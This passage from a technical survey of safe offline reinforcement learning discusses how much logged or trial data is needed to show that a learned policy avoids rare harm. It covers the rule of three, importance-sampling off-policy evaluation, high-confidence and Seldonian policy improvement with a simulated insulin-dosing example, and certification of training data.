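Keeping failures out of the policy seems safer when the log has plenty of successful runs that passed close to the danger, and when it labels only whole runs, not individual steps, as failed. The critic or a retrieval step can then guide the policy to the right examples, and a wrong guess about which step caused the failure does less damage. The direct evidence from the navigation study is weak, but the towel-folding results also suggest that the policy should not copy unlabelled mistakes.

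Training the policy on failures has more support when successes are scarce, as they were in Abdolmaleki and colleagues' stacking data and on the hardest maths problems in the tests of TOPR. It requires reasonably accurate labels for individual actions, and either a limit on the push away from failures or an input that separates good actions from bad ones.

None of these studies compares the approaches on one fixed log with the same critic. The closest comparison is in the fleet study, where FERT's average success rate over five tasks was 11.5 percentage points higher than RECAP's. But FERT kept collecting data while RECAP had a single round of offline training, and only RECAP's data included human corrections.

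For a fair comparison, researchers would train one critic on the full log and use it to train four policies: one that copies only successful runs, one that copies every action with a good label, one that learns from all actions with their labels, and one that pushes away from the bad actions. The second policy is important because, in theory, it should match the third. The researchers would repeat this with failures making up 1%, 10% and 50% of the log, and count harmful outcomes rather than successes. To detect a fall in collisions from 12.3% to 10.9% with 80% probability, they would need nearly 8,000 test runs per policy, compared with the 450 in the navigation study.

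## Can a fixed dataset show that a policy avoids rare harm?

If distinguishing two fairly common collision rates takes nearly 8,000 test runs per policy, rarer harms should be even harder to measure. In offline learning, the evidence must also come from a log recorded before the policy existed. The easiest policy to evaluate is one that acts exactly as the log records, because every recorded run then tests it.

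### What a clean record rules out

Suppose an action causes harm with probability p, independently at each use. The chance of n harmless uses in a row is (1 − p)^n. Setting this chance to 5% gives a 95% upper bound on p:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

This is called the *rule of three*. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering et al., 1995) recommends it to surgeons who have not yet had a disastrous complication with a procedure, provided n is above 30.

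The earlier log with 500 clean uses of the risky action therefore rules out only harm rates above 0.6%, six times the true rate of 0.1%. Showing that a rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean uses, and more if the record contains even one harm:

| Harm rate to rule out | Uses needed if none caused harm | Uses needed if one did |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 470 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 4,700 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 47,000 |

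If human drivers average 100 million miles between fatal crashes, a self-driving car would have to drive about 300 million miles without one to show that it is at least as safe.

These numbers apply when the uses are independent and conditions stay the same. Three thousand steps from 15 runs on one dry afternoon provide much less evidence than 3,000 separate trips, and they provide no evidence about wet floors.

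### Reweighting runs from another policy

A newly trained policy usually acts differently from the behaviour policy, so recorded runs do not test it directly. *Off-policy evaluation* estimates how a new policy would perform from runs that another policy produced. The standard method, importance sampling, gives more weight to runs that the new policy would be more likely to produce:

$$\hat J(\pi)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}R_i\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\mu(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

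R_i is the outcome of run i, and the product compares the new policy π with the behaviour policy μ at each of the run's T steps. If R_i is 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, the formula estimates the new policy's collision rate.

Suppose each run has ten choices between a gentle and a sharp turn. The recorded drivers chose each half the time, while the new policy turns gently 90% of the time. A log of 1,000 runs would typically look like this:

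| Gentle turns in the run | Number of runs | Weight of each run | Expected share of total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 357 | 35% |
| 9 | 10 | 40 | 39% |
| 8 | 44 | 4.4 | 19% |
| 7 or fewer | 945 | 0.5 or less | 7% |

The estimated collision rate would be at least 36% if the one run with ten gentle turns ended in a collision, and zero if no run did. About 38% of such logs would have no run with ten gentle turns, although the new policy would make ten gentle turns in about a third of its runs.

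Dividing the number of recorded runs by the average squared weight gives a rough measure of how many useful runs remain. In this example, the average squared weight is 1.64^10, or about 141, so about seven useful runs remain out of 1,000. With 20 turns per run, less than one would remain. If the new policy differed from the recorded drivers at only one turn, about 610 would remain.

A log can therefore support much stronger claims about small changes to the recorded policy than about large ones. *Policy Optimization via Importance Sampling* (2018) accounts for this with a lower bound on performance that falls as the new policy moves away from the recorded one.

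*High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) tested several such bounds on 100,000 runs of a simulated car that has to climb out of a valley. Scores ranged from 0 to 1. After weighting, they averaged 0.191, but the largest was about 316 and the largest possible value was about 2.5 billion. One standard bound depends on that largest possible value, so it showed with 95% confidence only that the policy's true score was above −5,831,000.

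The paper's own method caps each weighted score before averaging. Capping cannot raise the average, so the lower bound remains valid. The resulting bound was 0.154.

Capping weighted collisions would make a policy look safer than it is. A better method is to score each harmless run as 1 and put a lower bound on the share of harmless runs. To show a harm rate below 0.1%, that bound would have to exceed 99.9%. In the car test, the bound was 19% below the average even with 100,000 runs.

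The choice of score also matters for actions that appear in no recorded run, because they add nothing to the estimate. Scoring collisions as 1 in effect treats these actions as never harmful, while scoring harmless runs as 1 treats them as always harmful.

### Why a good fit does not show that a critic is right

A critic can estimate a new policy's value one step at a time, which avoids multiplying many importance weights, but its estimate can still be wrong even if it fits the logged data perfectly.

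In the shelf example, the policy brakes at the near position, but no recorded run shows the result of braking there. The critic's estimate for "middle, straight on" is 0 if it values braking at 0, and −9 if it values braking at −10. Both sets of estimates satisfy the Bellman equation exactly on every recorded transition. Testing the critic on held-out data from the log would not help, because no part of the log contains braking.

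*Accountable Off-Policy Evaluation With Kernel Bellman Statistics* (2020) handles this by reporting the highest and lowest values given by any value function that fits the log well enough. For the middle position, that range would include both −9 and 0. The method narrows the range by assuming that the true value function is fairly smooth, but this cannot be confirmed from the log where data are missing.

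### Changing the policy only when the evidence is strong enough

Some researchers build the statistical test into the learning algorithm, so that it proposes a new policy only if the data support it. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, do this in three steps:

1. **Split the log.** One fifth of the runs go into a training set and the rest into a test set.
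2. **Choose one candidate.** The algorithm uses the training set to find a policy that should perform well and pass the test.
3. **Test it.** The algorithm computes a lower bound on the candidate's performance from the test set. If the bound reaches a level set by the user, such as the current policy's performance, it returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found".

The separate test set matters because testing many policies on the same data makes it likely that an unsafe one will pass. If 20 unsafe policies each had an independent 5% chance of passing, at least one would pass 64% of the time.

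On the simulated car task, the strictest version never changed the policy with 50 runs but found improvements with 900. A version that kept the candidate closer to the initial policy needed only 400 runs. The share of policies wrongly declared safe was below 0.6%, compared with the permitted 5%.

The permitted error applies to each new policy separately. *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrects the bound for k rounds of improvement to k times the error permitted in one round. With 5% per round, the chance of accepting at least one unsafe policy in ten rounds could be as high as 50%.

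Thomas, da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, extend the idea to any harm that a user can define. They call an algorithm *Seldonian*, after a character in Isaac Asimov's novels, if it satisfies:

$$\Pr\big(g(a(D))\le 0\big)\ge 1-\delta$$

Here a(D) is the policy that algorithm a produces from data D, g is positive if that policy behaves unacceptably, and δ is the permitted chance of failure. In the reinforcement-learning version, a policy is unacceptable if it causes more harm on average than the current one, so a new policy can pass while causing as much harm as the current one.

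The guarantee is only probabilistic. An earlier version of the work, *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (Thomas, da Silva and colleagues, 2017), states that it is generally impossible to guarantee that undesirable behaviour will never occur. The method also does not prevent harms the user never thought of.

### Insulin doses for a simulated patient

Thomas, da Silva and colleagues tested the method on insulin doses for a simulated adult with type 1 diabetes. Too much insulin before a meal can cause dangerously low blood sugar, while too little leaves blood sugar high. The dose followed a standard formula:

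$$\text{dose}=\frac{\text{blood sugar}-\text{target}}{CF}+\frac{\text{carbohydrates in the meal}}{CR}$$

CF and CR settings vary from person to person. A physician would choose a plausible range for each, and the patient would use a random pair from those ranges each day. The pairs must vary because a log with only one pair could not show how any other would work.

The algorithm considered 27 narrower ranges. It used reweighting to check with 95% confidence that a range would not increase low blood sugar. It then chose the range with the best predicted overall result among those that passed. The comparison algorithm skipped the safety check.

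In 200 trials, the algorithm without the check often increased low blood sugar when it had little data, even though its reward penalised low blood sugar. The Seldonian algorithm never did, and it found a new policy sometimes after one month of data, frequently from about 75 days, and always after about five months. The algorithm without the check also needed about 75 days of data before at least 95% of its policies were safe, so the check caused little delay.

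By the rule of three, 200 trials without a failure put the failure rate below about 1.5% for this patient and a given amount of data. However, low blood sugar was not rare for this patient. It occurred about 1% of the time under the initial settings, or roughly 15 minutes a day, so even a short log contained a lot of evidence about it. The new policies also often increased the time with high blood sugar, which the safety check did not cover.

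### The objection that such tests refuse too often

An algorithm that always returned "No Solution Found" would meet any safety requirement but be useless. *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015) notes that strict confidence intervals are usually too pessimistic in practice, so researchers use approximations. Thomas and colleagues say that strict Seldonian methods for reinforcement learning often need a lot of data. They call their diabetes algorithm "quasi-Seldonian" because it uses an approximate test.

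One argument for refusing a new policy when the evidence is weak is that the current policy stays in place. This is convincing if the current policy is acceptable, but less so if it is harmful or doesn't exist.

Another reply is that better methods need less data. *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) trains a model of the environment and repeats the estimate of the policy's performance on many resampled versions of the log. This method needed far less data than reweighting alone, but errors in the model can bias the result.

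Some refusals also come from a crude test rather than weak evidence. Showing that a harm rate is below 0.1% takes about 1.5 million clean runs with Hoeffding's inequality, a common strict bound, but only 3,000 with the rule of three.

The usual approximations are dangerous for rare harm, though. A t-test estimates uncertainty from the variation between runs. If 500 runs of a policy were all harmless, there is no variation, so the test's upper bound on the harm rate is zero. Resampling those runs also gives a harm rate of zero every time. For harms missing from the log, these methods would pass policies that a strict test would reject.

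### What a benchmark pass shows

Most safety results for offline methods come from DSRL, where a policy passes if its average cost per run is within the limit. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* points out that limiting expected total cost does not directly address violations in individual states. Its method, FOCAL, aims for safety in every state, but the supporting evidence is still average cost.

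A low average is also weak evidence that a policy avoids rare harm. Even 100 test runs without a violation would rule out only violation rates above 3%.

### Certifying the training data

Haroon and Fleming's guarantee, which covers the training data rather than the policy, comes from a procedure with four steps:

1. **Score the runs.** A network learns to rate states from comparisons that say which of two short clips is safer. Each run's score is the average rating of its states.
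2. **Label a sample.** Someone checks 200 randomly chosen runs and records whether each exceeded the cost limit.
3. **Choose a cutoff.** Starting with the top 15% of runs by score, the procedure tests whether it can rule out that more than 25% of the selected runs are unsafe. If so, it tries a larger selection, and it stops at the first failure.
4. **Clone the selection.** If even the first test fails, the procedure reports that it has no certificate and clones a cautious selection anyway.

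About 30 of the 200 labelled runs would fall in the top 15%. With the 10% error rate that Haroon and Fleming used, the first test passes if at most four of those 30 are unsafe. Even if all 30 were safe, the test could show only that less than about 7% of the selection is unsafe. This helps explain why the procedure never issued a certificate when they lowered the permitted unsafe share from 25% to 5%. Ruling out an unsafe share above 0.1% in a very large log would take about 2,300 labelled runs within the selection, all of them safe.

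The cloned policies stayed within the cost limit on 12 of 15 DSRL tasks, but the procedure certified the data for only 4. One reason for the gap is that a run with a cost of 26 counts as fully unsafe when the limit is 25, although copying it may do little harm.

Safe data can also produce an unsafe policy. On a swimming task, only 14.5% of the selected runs were unsafe, but the policy cloned from them had an average cost of 59, against a limit of 20. On two other tasks, Haroon and Fleming cloned only runs within a cost limit of 25, and the policies still had average costs of 33 and 44.

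The 10% error rate is the chance, over all possible label samples, that the procedure issues a wrong certificate. The share of issued certificates that are wrong can be higher. If the procedure certifies a dataset in only 20% of possible label samples, up to half of those certificates could be wrong. On one walking task, it issued a certificate in fewer than 1% of samples, and all of those certificates were wrong.

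Haroon and Fleming also tested the finished policies by running them. Across all 15 tasks, they bounded the chance that a run exceeds the cost limit at 22.4%, compared with 62.7% for policies cloned from the whole log. They consider this stronger evidence about a particular policy than the data certificate, but it requires test runs. The 22.4% bound also shows that a good average can fall far short of evidence that harm is rare.

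### Trials that could support a claim about rare harm

The most direct evidence would come from running the policy under supervision without changing it. About 3,000 independent runs without harm would support a claim that the harm rate is below 0.1% in similar conditions. If the developers then changed the policy, they would have to start counting again. They should count every intervention by the supervisor as a harm, since the run might otherwise have ended in harm.

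Simulated trials take fewer resources than real ones. *SMC-ES* (2026) searches for policies that rarely violate a safety limit or fall short of a stated reward in random simulated scenarios. The user chooses the maximum probability of such failures and the level of confidence that a policy stays within it. The result applies to the real world only to the extent that the simulator matches it. For example, simulated runs can't reveal a slippery patch of floor that the simulator leaves out, however many are run.

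Developers can also collect data with a policy that acts more like the new one. In the turning example, 1,000 runs were worth about seven because the recorded drivers turned gently only half the time. If other drivers turned gently 80% of the time, 1,000 of their runs would be worth about 545. The developers would need to record the probability of each choice, and someone would have to judge the new driving style safe enough to try.

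Knowledge from outside the log can help too. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that when an event has not yet happened, analysts should state what they already know about its probability instead of relying on a cautious upper bound. If engineering tests of a brake are as informative as 10,000 uses without a failure, the upper bound on its failure rate is already about 0.03%. Another 500 uses without a failure barely change that bound, so the safety claim depends mostly on the engineering tests.

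For severe harms, the trial itself may be unacceptable. If a policy's true harm rate is 0.1%, a trial of 3,000 runs will cause three harms on average. Developers can accept that for dropped boxes, but for deaths they would need a supervisor who can reliably step in, or a simulator they have good reason to trust.
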